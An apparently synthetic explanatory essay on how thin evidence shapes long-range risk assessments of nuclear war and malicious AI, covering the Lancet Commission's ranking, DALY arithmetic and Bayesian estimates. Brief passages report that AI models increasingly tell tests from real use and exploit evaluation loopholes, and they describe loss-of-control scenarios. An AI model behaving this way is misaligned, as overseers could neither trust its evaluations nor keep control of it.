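# How Thin Evidence Shapes Long-Range Assessments of Threats Such as Nuclear War and Malicious AI

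## What long-range threat assessments are and why their evidence is thin

A long-range threat assessment is a judgement, made to guide policy, of how likely and how harmful a danger is over a period of decades. Ministries and parliaments have to divide money and attention now among dangers such as nuclear war and large attacks carried out with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these dangers have never materialised, and nuclear war has happened only once, in 1945, when a single country had the bomb. Assessors therefore work mostly from indirect evidence.

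Committees usually write these assessments. Legislatures turn to national academies. The US Congress, for example, directed the Department of Defense to commission the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), which reviews ways of estimating nuclear dangers but gives no estimate of its own. Intelligence services write for ministers and military commanders, often in secret. International scientific panels write for many governments at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, is one example, written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Medicine took up the subject late. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, an article in *BMJ Global Health*, describes catastrophic risks as largely outside mainstream public health, and the Lancet Commission that reported in October 2026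 was unusual in listing nuclear war alongside obesity.

A long-range threat assessment may not give a single overall number, and that number may not be the useful part anyway. The National Academies called the policy relevance of an overall figure for nuclear risk "unclear", because the uncertainties are so large and because decision makers differ in how much risk they will accept. The committee saw more value in comparisons, such as the risk with and without a particular safeguard. But comparisons can also fail, because analysts often do not know whether a proposed measure would do good or harm on balance. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* gives cutting arsenals as an example. A careful assessment can still list the ways things might go wrong, state the assumptions behind each probability, and indicate which missing facts matter most. Officials make the decision, and they also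 have to consider laws, budgets and allies.

### The four questions of risk

People use "risk" to mean a hazard, the chance of an accident, the damage an accident would do, or the chance and damage together. To keep these meanings apart, the National Academies break risk into four questions. The first three come from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, and the fourth comes from 2011 work by Paté-Cornell.

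1. What can happen, and in particular what can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
3. What would the consequences be?
4. Over what period might it happen?

The first question limits all the others, because leaving out a scenario makes the total risk come out too low. The second and third often have to be answered together. "Nuclear war" covers everything from one small weapon on a battlefield to the destruction of several large cities, so one probability paired with one death toll would describe very little of it. Analysts with enough information instead draw a curve that shows, for every level of harm, the probability that the actual harm will exceed that level within the stated period.

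Writers most easily leave out the period, and without it a probability has no meaning. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war is 1% in any one year, and that this rate never changes. The chance of getting through a year without war is 0.99, the chance of getting through 75 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 75 times, and the chance of at least one war is whatever remains:

1 − 0.99^75 ≈ 0.53

A 1% chance each year adds up to about 53% over 75 years, but a little under 10% over ten years. Assessments use both periods. The National Academies considered nuclear conflicts within roughly the next ten years, and the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* gives the commission's period as 2025 to 2100. Two panels that agreed on the annual risk could therefore publish 10% and 53%, and a newspaper could report a fivefold disagreement. Readers could also mistake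 a 1% chance over 75 years for an annual figure, when it is only about 1 in 7,500 a year.

The constant rate is a strong assumption. If the yearly risk started at 1% and then fell by a twentieth every year, the 75-year total would be about 18%. This is why the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the second phase of the same study, asks analysts to name a period and allow for change over time.

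### Direct evidence, surrogate evidence and the limits of knowledge

Direct evidence consists of observations of the event itself, which for nuclear war means Hiroshima and Nagasaki. All other evidence is surrogate evidence, which comes from a similar event and is used when direct evidence is missing. For example, no country test-fires its missiles with live warheads, so engineers estimate the reliability of the whole weapon from flights with inert payloads and then correct for the differences. Surrogate evidence is best in cases like this, where the differences are known.

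In most cases, the evidence is less closely related to the threat. Researchers extrapolate from reactor accidents and releases of toxic substances to predict how a society would behave after a nuclear attack. Researchers studying the effect of such an attack on the climate have observed soot above large wildfires absorbing sunlight, warming the air around it and rising into the stratosphere. This supports one step in the argument that smoke from burning cities would dim the sun for years, but it doesn't show how much soot a burning city would produce.

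Assessments of AI also rely on surrogate evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such tests measure how much a model helps, but not whether anyone wants to carry out an attack or has the materials and considerable practical skill it requires.

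Better evidence can reduce some kinds of uncertainty but not others. The National Academies give the example of a radiation detector that sometimes gives false alarms. Engineers may not know how often it does so, but testing could reduce this epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Even if they knew the exact rate, they could not predict whether a false alarm would occur next Tuesday. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, and the main remedy is a better detector. Delaying a decision to gather more evidence may help when the uncertainty is epistemic, provided there is time and the research is affordable, but it does little to reduce aleatory uncertainty. Research doesn't always narrow the range of uncertainty either, since it can reveal sources of error that nobody had considered.

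A single probability usually combines uncertainty about whether an event will happen with uncertainty about its underlying rate. For example, a panel might be unable to tell whether the yearly probability of nuclear war is 0.1% or 1%, and give the two equal weight. Over 75 years, the lower rate implies a 7% chance of war and the higher one 53%, so the panel's estimate is the average, 30%. This is the war's likelihood, meaning how probable the panel judges it to be within the stated period. But the estimate is fragile, because one convincing study could move it most of the way to 7% or 53%.

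A second term, confidence, describes this fragility. It means how well the evidence supports a judgement, which is separate from the likelihood the judgement states. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, use a coin to show how much the two can differ. An analyst should put the likelihood of heads at one in two, which is as uncertain as a forecast can get, but should have high confidence in that estimate because a closer look at the coin would hardly change it. The imaginary panel's 30% looks like a more definite forecast but deserves much less confidence.

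Friedman and Zeckhauser's real example is a 2007 American intelligence estimate, which judged Iran "unlikely" to be able to enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013. They wrote out four statements that all fit this wording. The chance could be about 10% or about 40%, and in either case the analysts could be relying on solid information or on speculation. A president might reasonably act differently on each statement. The estimate's introductory pages explained likelihood and confidence correctly, but its main findings used "confidence" 19 times to mean how likely a statement was to be true, and never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same prediction. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, now guards against this confusion by forbidding analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in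 the same sentence.

### Four ways the evidence can be poor

Low confidence can have several causes, which call for different remedies. The most obvious is that there are few events to count. Nuclear war is close to the extreme. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* describes estimates of its likelihood as largely intuitive and ranging from zero to certainty. Malicious use of AI, meaning deliberate use by people to cause harm, is a mixed case. Scams, blackmail and fraud with AI-generated material are well documented, and evidence of AI in real cyberattacks is growing. But there is no record of the catastrophes that worry long-range assessors most, such as a mass-casualty biological attack planned with a model's help. Documented frauds are direct evidence about fraud but, at most, weak surrogate evidence about such an attack. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Lancet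 Commission had no history to model when it estimated the odds of human extinction, and that it relied on experts and on superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

Some events may also have happened without outsiders knowing. Nuclear assessors lack a full list of near misses, the accidents and false alarms that could have led to war but did not, partly because states keep them secret. The data in neighbouring fields are little better. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database contains 13 events involving radiological weapons. The National Academies note that one person accounts for ten of them, all envelopes of radioactive minerals posted to Japanese government offices over three days, so a yearly rate calculated from the 13 would mostly reflect that person's actions.

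Secrecy and poor record-keeping probably weaken the evidence on malicious AI more than the evidence on nuclear war, because there are many more events to miss. Victims of fraud may not know that AI wrote the message. Much of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own analyses, and systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime remain limited. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only public information, so it could have missed a confidential register, though such a register would be of little use to an outside panel.

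Old data can also mislead, because past frequencies are a guide to the future only if the system that produced them has stayed the same, and the nuclear system has changed. The National Academies put the world's stockpile at some 13,000 weapons, down by more than 80% from its Cold War peak. The Soviet Union has collapsed, more states have nuclear weapons, and attackers can now target warning systems through computer networks. Counting a decades-old false alarm overstates today's danger if engineers have since repaired the fault behind it, but leaving it out understates the danger if the same carelessness survives in a newer system. This makes the shortage of events harder to fix by looking further back, since the older the events are, the less they resemble anything that could happen now.

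Evidence about AI also goes out of date, within months. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. A year earlier the figure had been under ten minutes, and the half-hour figure is now out of date too. Statistics on what criminals managed to do with the AI tools of 2024 are a reliable record of the past, but a doubtful basis for a forecast to 2030, let alone to 2100.

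Finally, because adversaries adapt, their past behaviour is weak evidence even when the record of it is complete. Seismologists also deal with rare disasters and incomplete records, but governments and terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can study defences and aim for the weakest points. Thieves at well-guarded sites often succeed with tactics that the designers of the security system had not foreseen, so a long run without thefts may only mean that nobody has yet tried a method that works. Nuclear states also adapt to each other. One country's missile defence, which it regards as protection, may lead a rival to build more missiles, and experts disagree about whether such defences raise or lower the risk of war.

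People who misuse AI can also adapt by changing their methods when a safeguard blocks them. Unlike nuclear states, they can try often, because each attempt takes few resources. AI is also hard to test. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because guards often perform differently on the day of an inspection. In both cases, a good result is weaker evidence until someone has checked, without warning, what happens on an ordinary day.

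## How the Lancet Commission defined and ranked seventeen threats

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health assessed nuclear war and malicious AI on the same scale as smoking and high blood pressure. Its co-chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), and Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. They announced the commission in the medical journal *The Lancet* in December 2022 and presented the results in Berlin on 11 October 2026.

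The two threats that ended up at the top of the ranking were not prominent at the start. When IHME (2022) introduced the project, it listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, demographic change, high body mass index and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs. It left room for others but did not name AI or nuclear weapons. UNFPA, describing the work in progress, included AI among the themes that about 30 commissioners were considering. Shortly before the commission finished, CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast from a Washington think tank, still called malicious AI a "wildcard" that the commission had to take into account. The commissioners therefore had to fit at least one very speculative danger into a method health statisticians had developed for measuring disease.

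### Counting the health loss that policy could avoid

The commission defined threats as the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still reduce. Under this definition, a threat need not be sudden, violent or new. Anderson reports that Kanem called the definition "deliberately inclusive" and said this was why obesity and poor education were on the same list as nuclear war. According to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026), the commission examined hundreds of candidates, using IHME's analysis of 204 countries and territories, and kept 17 that governments, funders and industry could realistically act on.

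The commission compared the threats using disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health counts as two. The commission estimated that COVID-19 caused about 500 million DALYs worldwide. Its baseline forecast for all diseases and injuries together is 246 billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100.

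The commission did not rank threats by the total number of DALYs they would cause. For each threat it modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one, added up the expected losses in each from 2025 to 2100, and took the difference:

avoidable DALYs = expected DALYs in the worst future − expected DALYs in the best future

Suppose a disease would cause 10 billion DALYs if governments neglected it and 4 billion if they did everything that could reasonably be hoped for. Its score would be 6 billion, because no available policy would prevent the other 4 billion. For climate change, the commission compared warming of about 1.8°C with 4.4°C and estimated 1.89 billion avoidable DALYs. A milder worst case would have lowered that figure, so every score depends partly on which futures the modellers considered plausible.

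To calculate the expected harm from a disaster that may never happen, the modellers have to multiply the harm by the probability that it occurs. Europa Press reports that, after the commission weighed impact and probability together, preventing nuclear conflict could avoid about 133 million deaths. This figure is an average over futures with and without a nuclear war, not the death toll of a single war. If policy could remove the whole danger, a 13% chance of a war that killed a billion people would give roughly this average, as would a 2.7% chance of a war that killed five billion.

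### A pyramid with two rules of order

The commission arranged its results as a pyramid with three layers. The top layer holds threats with the potential to cause human extinction by 2100, and it contains only nuclear conflict and malicious AI. Below it are fifteen "major catastrophic threats", and below those is the wider range of diseases and risks that shape health over the century. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, lists the fifteen:

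- air pollution, climate change, conventional armed conflict and naturally occurring pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, high blood pressure, obesity, poor mental health and unhealthy ageing
- smoking and high alcohol use
- income inequality, low educational attainment and the collapse of international funding for health

A threat needed one billion DALYs, about the burden of two COVID-19 pandemics, to reach the middle layer. Accounts differ on what this figure measures. At the launch, Kanem described it as the burden each threat will cause in the reference scenario, the commission's baseline forecast, while Dockrill applies it only to the avoidable part. The difference would matter for an illness that causes great suffering whatever governments do, because its total burden could easily exceed a billion DALYs even if its avoidable burden were well below that. Dockrill's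 version fits the commission's definition of a threat better. Under either version, the threshold is fairly low, at about 0.4% of the 246 billion DALYs in the baseline forecast.

News reports give the avoidable burden for six of the seventeen threats:

| Threat | Layer of the pyramid | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | Middle | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | Middle | 16.1 billion |
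| Income inequality | Middle | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | Top | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | Top | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | Middle | 1.89 billion |

At least three threats in the middle layer of the pyramid have higher scores than either threat at the top, so the pyramid is not a ranking by DALYs. The commission used a different rule for the top layer, which depends on the worst harm a threat could cause and hardly at all on its expected harm. Malicious AI is therefore placed above obesity, which has more than twice its score but cannot end the human species.

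*Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports that the commission defined extinction from nuclear war as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. It considered outcomes ranging from no deaths, if no war happens, to extinction, which would result mainly from famine. Smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests even far from the fighting.

### What stood behind the top layer

IHME has decades of data on obesity but none on human extinction, so the commission took its probabilities from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts for the odds of various catastrophes by 2100. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.4%, and the AI specialists put it at 3%. These estimates were four years old when the commission published them, which is a long time in AI. They also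 differ by a factor of more than seven, although both groups answered the same question.

The commission had a little more evidence for nuclear war. Cribb quotes its report as counting 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, and as concluding that the risk "is not hypothetical". That conclusion is reasonable, since 21 close calls in 63 years is one every three years, and secrecy probably hides others. But to turn the count into a probability, an analyst would also have to know what share of close calls lead to war, and in this record the share is zero. The same passage of the report relies on superforecasters for its claim that nuclear conflict could cause extinction. So informed opinion supports placing both threats in the top layer, and the list of accidents adds some support for nuclear war.

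Cribb also writes that AI experts collectively put the risk of extinction at 10%. This conflicts with the 3% that Anderson found in the commission's report, and Cribb names no survey or time period for it. The number may have come from another group of experts, or from a question about a catastrophe short of extinction. Figures around 10% were already circulating. A month before the launch, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected other estimates, including 10 to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton said that anyone giving such numbers "is really just making a wild guess". The 10% is best not treated as a finding of the commission, but it is still useful for testing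 how much the ranking would change if a more pessimistic group were right.

The name "Malicious AI" is also misleading. It suggests criminals or hostile states, and much of the category is deliberate misuse, such as designing new pathogens, bringing down governments or destroying financial systems. But two of the pathways Cribb lists could cause harm without anyone intending it. One is false AI-generated information getting into medicine, politics and food supply. The other, last on the list, is loss of control, in which an AI system with general abilities and goals its makers did not intend takes steps that disempower or kill people.

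The tournament's question about extinction caused by AI fits the broad category better than the narrow one, so a minister who read 0.4% or 3% as the chance that terrorists will use AI to exterminate humanity would be misinterpreting the figure. The distinction also matters for policy, because screening synthetic DNA orders might stop someone who wants to build a pathogen but would do little about an AI system that had got into critical infrastructure.

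The boundary with pandemics is also unclear. The middle layer includes *naturally occurring* pandemics, and the top layer includes pathogens designed with AI. A pathogen engineered without AI does not clearly fit either category.

### Why asteroids and mirror life are missing

The commission left out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes because it judged them too unlikely to happen before 2100, though it accepted that they could in theory cause extinction. It also left out mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Nobody has made such an organism yet, but some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise one. Dockrill reports that the commission thought it too early to put numbers on the danger. Cribb mentions other omissions, including exposure to plastics, pesticides and heavy metals. People are already living with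 these, but the commission did not think the evidence good enough for a reliable forecast.

Excluding asteroids amounts to judging with fairly high confidence that an impact is unlikely, since astronomers can count craters and track objects in space. Excluding mirror life or plastics, however, implies nothing about how likely or harmful they are. The ranking doesn't show this difference, because any excluded threat gets no score and probably no money.

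It is also hard to see why loss of control over AI should qualify if mirror life does not. Neither mirror life nor an AI system that could escape human control and kill everyone existed when the commission wrote. There is more evidence about AI in general, and far more money is going into building it. But for extinction specifically, the most obvious difference is that someone had already asked a group of forecasters about AI and published their answers. If that decided the matter, the commission's list partly reflects which questions other people had happened to ask by 2022.

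### How much the ranking depends on one probability

A simple calculation shows how sensitive the position of AI is to the choice of experts. It is an illustration and not part of the commission's modelling. Suppose that human extinction would cost 400 billion DALYs. This is what eight billion people would lose if each of them lost 50 years of healthy life, with nothing added for people who would have been born later. The expected loss is then:

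expected loss = probability of extinction by 2100 × 400 billion DALYs

| Probability | Whose estimate | Expected loss | Position beside the commission's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | Nobody's; chosen to hit the threshold | 1 billion DALYs | Exactly at the threshold |
| 0.4% | Superforecasters | 1.6 billion DALYs | Just below climate change |
| 3% | AI specialists | 12 billion DALYs | Between nuclear conflict and income inequality |
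| 10% | "AI experts", according to Cribb | 40 billion DALYs | Far above obesity |

An extinction risk of 0.25% over 75 years is about 1 in 30,000 a year. Nobody can distinguish such a risk from one that is half or twice that size, yet the difference would decide whether the threat passed the one-billion mark. AI would overtake obesity in the ranking at a probability of about 5.8%. Replacing the superforecasters' figure with the AI specialists' changes the expected loss by more than 10 billion DALYs, over five times the commission's score for climate change.

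The assumption about harm matters much less. The commission's nuclear figures imply about 70 DALYs per death, presumably because they include illness among survivors. Using 70 instead of 50 would raise the harm from extinction to 560 billion DALYs and every result in the table by 40%, whereas moving from 0.4% to 10% multiplies the result by 25.

The figures for obesity and AI measure different things. The 23.1 billion DALYs for obesity are the difference between two futures, so they include only the harm that policy could avoid. The AI calculation counts the entire expected loss from extinction, as if the right policies could eliminate the risk. If they could only halve it, the AI specialists' 3% would yield 6 billion avoidable DALYs, and AI would drop below nuclear conflict. However, the calculation leaves out AI disasters short of extinction, and including them would raise the total.

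For the same reasons, nobody can infer from the commission's score which experts it believed. The score of 10.4 billion would correspond to a probability of 2.6% in this arithmetic, which looks close to the AI specialists' answer, but a lower probability of extinction combined with a fair chance of smaller disasters could produce the same total.

Even with these corrections, the order of the list depends heavily on whose probability estimate is used. Estimates from informed people can put AI first or barely on the list. The commission's description does not narrow this range, because it wrote that both top threats combine an immense consequence with a probability "much less than one", which is true of every figure in the table.

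### One scale for obesity and nuclear war

The best argument for a common measure is that governments compare these dangers anyway. A treasury that funds a vaccine programme and cuts a biosecurity office has judged their relative importance, usually without writing it down. If the comparison is in DALYs, other people can check it and see, for example, that AI needs a probability of almost 6% to overtake obesity. The measure also helps keep attention on less dramatic threats such as poor education, which scores 16.1 billion. And because the commission counted only avoidable harm, the scores direct attention to things that governments can change. Murray described the estimates as showing "how much health loss could be avoided in each area".

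The main objection is that a shared unit makes very different kinds of evidence look alike. Cribb reports that the commission's modelling gives 81 million deaths from conventional wars by 2100, most of them in Africa. The figure for nuclear conflict is 133 million avoidable deaths. The estimate for conventional war has a long historical record behind it, while the nuclear estimate rests mostly on opinion. Because the two figures are similar in size, a reader can't tell from them that one could be wrong by a factor of ten.

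Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, has argued that estimates of AI risk such as 10% or 20% are unscientific because they can be neither verified nor falsified. She was talking about the wider debate in September, but her objection also applies to the 0.4% and 3% estimates. It is a good reason to have little confidence in them but a weaker reason to leave AI out of the comparison, because a budget that assigns AI no expected harm also relies on an unverifiable estimate.

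The climate score covers only direct damage that researchers can measure now, so it omits displacement, drought and effects on mental health. It also stops in 2100, although the losses will continue. The seventeen scores overlap as well. The same stroke can count towards obesity, high blood pressure and smoking, so the commission warns against adding the scores together.

Dockrill explains that better schooling lowers the burden of disease partly by making people healthier and partly by slowing population growth. When fewer people are born, fewer can fall ill, so the DALY total falls even if nobody's health improves. Because the DALY treats a smaller population as a gain in this way, it is an awkward unit for measuring extinction.

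Expected values also do not reflect whether a loss is permanent. In the calculation above, a 0.4% chance of extinction counts the same as the certain loss of 1.6 billion DALYs, or about three COVID-19 pandemics. The world recovered from one such pandemic and would probably recover from three more. Many people would therefore give priority to avoiding the small chance of extinction, without having miscalculated. The separate top layer allows for this view by keeping the two threats visible even if their scores turn out to be low. With probabilities this weak, that is probably better than placing AI fourth or tenth in a single list.

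Press coverage focused on the top of the pyramid. The headline of Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) omits the likelihood. So does that of Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), but a summary line adds that the likelihood of both dangers "remains low". The warning of an "apocalypse" came from an editorial that *The Lancet* printed with the report, according to bdnews24.com's *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026), which retells coverage in *The Guardian*.

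Some commentators went further than the evidence allowed. Cribb wrote that the commission had voiced the fear of annihilation with "higher confidence", although he also reports that it called its own conclusion about the two threats "tenuous". 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), whose title means "The Lancet warns: AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity", is a commentary that a user uploaded to a Chinese news portal. It includes Khlaaf's objection and cites the scores of 10.4 and 9.35 billion DALYs. These differ by only 11%, far less than the disagreement among the forecasters. Each score also combines probability with harm, so AI's higher score does not show that it is more likely to cause extinction.

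## Estimating the risk of nuclear war from a record without one

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The Lancet Commission took its estimate of the risk of nuclear war from forecasters. Assessors who want to calculate the risk themselves have to start from about eighty years without nuclear war, an incomplete list of accidents and false alarms, and what they know about weapons and governments. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that there is too little direct evidence for an empirical estimate. Analysts can still do the calculation, and it helps them see which parts of the answer come from the record and which from their own assumptions.

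### Seven ways a war could start

An analyst first has to list the ways a war could begin. The National Academies' committee grouped them into seven classes:

- *Preventive*: a state attacks now because it expects a rival to become more dangerous later.
- *Preemptive*: a state attacks because it believes its rival is about to. Some Indian officials have suggested that India might try to destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons before Pakistan could use them.
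- *Escalatory*: a conventional war grows. In a war over Taiwan, American strikes on missiles that can carry either kind of warhead might look to China like the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.
- *Catalytic*: a third party draws two nuclear states into war with each other.
- *Accidental*: a technical fault launches or sets off a weapon. In March 2022 a malfunction during maintenance sent an Indian missile into Pakistan.
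- *Unauthorised*: someone without the authority to launch a weapon does so.
- *Misinformed*: leaders order an attack because of false information, such as a warning of missiles that do not exist.

The classes overlap, because an accident can also give leaders false information, so adding their seven probabilities would count some wars twice. The total could still be too low. The National Academies thought it possible, "and perhaps even likely", that the next nuclear conflict will start for a reason that current analyses have overlooked.

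Most of the nine methods the committee reviewed compare options rather than estimate how often wars occur. First-strike stability analysis, for instance, compares what each side would gain by attacking first in a crisis. Game theory works out the best moves for opponents whose preferences the analyst has to assume. Either could help a ministry judge whether a new missile would make a crisis more dangerous, but neither can be used to predict how many crises there will be. Probabilistic risk assessment comes closest to giving a probability of war, by breaking each route to war into steps and estimating the chance of each one. Order-of-magnitude estimates are cruder: the analyst starts with extreme upper and lower bounds and tries to narrow them.

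In the study's second phase, a National Academies committee spent seven months in classified meetings examining how the US government assesses these risks. It found many analyses of narrow questions but few of the overall risk. One exception was a tool at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. Analysts there estimate the risk that deterrence will fail with each nuclear-armed adversary and update the result daily. Their commander sends a weekly summary to the Secretary of Defense, and the president received at least two briefings based on it early in the Russia–Ukraine crisis. The tool is qualitative. It excludes minor conflicts and accidental launches, so an official who relied on it alone would miss at least one of the seven classes.

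A ministry choosing between two safeguards has good reason to heed the first-phase committee's doubts about the use of an overall figure. But an organisation that wants to compare the risk of nuclear war with that of obesity needs some figure, and the simplest way to get one is to count the years that have passed without a nuclear war.

### What eighty quiet years imply

Dividing wars by years gives 0/80, or no risk at all, which hardly anyone believes. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that avoids this answer. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen in the next trial is:

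(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With each year as a trial, no wars and 80 years, the result is 1/82, or about 1.2% for the next year. The effect is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without. For at least one war in the next *m* years, when none has happened so far, Laplace's rule gives:

m / (n + m + 1) = 75 / 156 ≈ 48%

A constant risk of 1.2% a year would mean a 60% chance of nuclear war over 75 years. Laplace's rule gives a lower chance because it treats the yearly rate as unknown, so each further year without nuclear war lowers the estimate for the next.

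Another common choice, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half a war and half a quiet year to the record. The chance of war in the next year is then 0.5/81, or about 0.6%. The chance of 75 quiet years in a row is the product of the chances for each successive year, from 80.5/81 to 154.5/155. This is about 0.72, which leaves a 28% chance of at least one war.

The "rule of three" gives an upper bound instead of an estimate. When an event has not happened in *n* trials, statisticians can rule out rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. For 80 years without a nuclear war, the upper bound is 3/80, or 3.75% a year, and there is no lower bound above zero. At 3.75% a year, the world would have had only about a 5% chance of getting through those 80 years without a nuclear war, and at any higher rate the chance would have been smaller.

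The imaginary years represent a prior, the analyst's belief before looking at the data. Someone with great faith in deterrence might start with one imaginary war and 999 imaginary quiet years. The table adds this person's results to the others.

| Method | Next year | Next 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| One imaginary war in 1,000 years | 0.09% | 6.5% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 28% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 48% |
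| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3.75% | 94% |

All four rows use the same eighty-year record. The prior dominates because there are no real wars to count, so the numerator comes entirely from the imaginary wars the prior adds. If there had been 20 wars in 80 years, Laplace's rule would give 25.6% for the next year and the Jeffreys prior 25.3%, so the choice between them would hardly matter. With no wars, switching between them roughly halves or doubles the estimated yearly risk.

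Neither choice is obviously right. Before any data, both imply a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year, which few people would say they believed in 1945. Analysts also have to decide where the record starts. If they include 1945 as a year with a war, Laplace's rule gives 2/83, or 2.4%, twice the earlier estimate. They could reasonably leave it out because Japan had no bomb to retaliate with, but then they are relying on a theory about deterrence as well as a count of years.

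All these figures estimate the chance of any use of a nuclear weapon in war, which has not happened since 1945, rather than the chance of a catastrophe. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* points out that a war with only a few high-altitude detonations, or a demonstration strike, might cause few casualties. If one use in ten grew into a global catastrophe, Laplace's 1.2% chance of use in the next year would imply a 0.12% chance of catastrophe. If one such catastrophe in a hundred then led to extinction, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 80,000. No data exist for either fraction. Small nuclear wars still belong in the assessment because they make larger ones more likely.

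### How slowly quiet years change an estimate

Another way to use the record is to compare two definite hypotheses. Suppose that the yearly risk of nuclear war is either 0.1% or 2%, and that an assessor in 1945 gave them even odds. After *n* quiet years, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives the higher rate this share of the assessor's belief:

0.98^n / (0.98^n + 0.999^n)

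If we start by assigning equal probability to a more dangerous world and a safer one, ten years without nuclear war lower the probability of the more dangerous world only from 50% to 45%, because it would get through a decade without war 82% of the time, compared with 99% for the safer world. After eighty years without war the probability is 18%, and it would take more than 150 years to fall to 5%.

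A war would have a much larger effect than a quiet year, because war is twenty times as likely in any given year at the higher rate. A war in the first year would have raised the probability assigned to that rate from 50% to 95%. After eighty quiet years, a war next year would raise it from 18% to 81%.

Quiet years are therefore poor evidence about whether a policy works. If a treaty halved the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of a decade without one would rise from 90% to 95%. Supporters who cited ten peaceful years as proof that the treaty worked would be mistaken, because those years would very probably have been peaceful without it. Opponents could make the same mistake about a new weapon that doubled the risk, by taking quiet years as proof that it was safe.

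### Survivor's bias

Some people argue that assessors should not learn even this much from the years without nuclear war. A war that killed everybody would have left nobody to examine the record, so anyone who examines it will find no such war, whether the risk was high or low. On this view, the assessor who began at 50% should still be at 50% after eighty years.

One reply is that the argument applies only to wars that would have left nobody to assess the risk. Survivors of a war that killed two billion people could still find that war in the record. Suppose that one nuclear war in ten would have left nobody to assess the risk. Among the possible histories in which assessors survive, the record is clean 23% of the time under the 2% rate and 93% of the time under the 0.1% rate. The higher rate then has a probability of 20%, compared with 18% in the ordinary calculation.

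Critics also reject the reasoning itself. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed his own death, yet he would be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, people in 1945 could have predicted that humanity was less likely to last eighty years in a dangerous world, so its survival is some evidence that the world was not so dangerous. This reply treats one's own existence as evidence, and philosophers disagree about when that is legitimate. The disagreement matters little for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could study them, but it would matter much more for a threat that either does nothing or kills everyone.

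### Near misses as partial evidence

Because quiet years provide so little information, analysts also study near misses. In 1960 the rising moon caused an American warning system to report, with "99.9% certainty", that the Soviet Union had launched long-range missiles. In the 1961 Goldsboro incident, a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* cites a declassified report that credited one low-voltage switch with preventing a disaster. A detonation there would have been an accident, and could have started a war only if leaders had mistaken it for an attack.

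*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, more than the Lancet Commission counted. But a longer list does not by itself give a better estimate. Suppose there were 60 incidents in eighty years and none led to war. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the chance of war per incident is 3/60, or 5%. With 0.75 incidents a year, the upper bound on the yearly risk is 5% × 0.75, or 3.75%, the same bound that came from counting years. If historians found another 60 incidents, the bound per incident would halve, the number of incidents per year would double, and the yearly bound would still be 3.75%.

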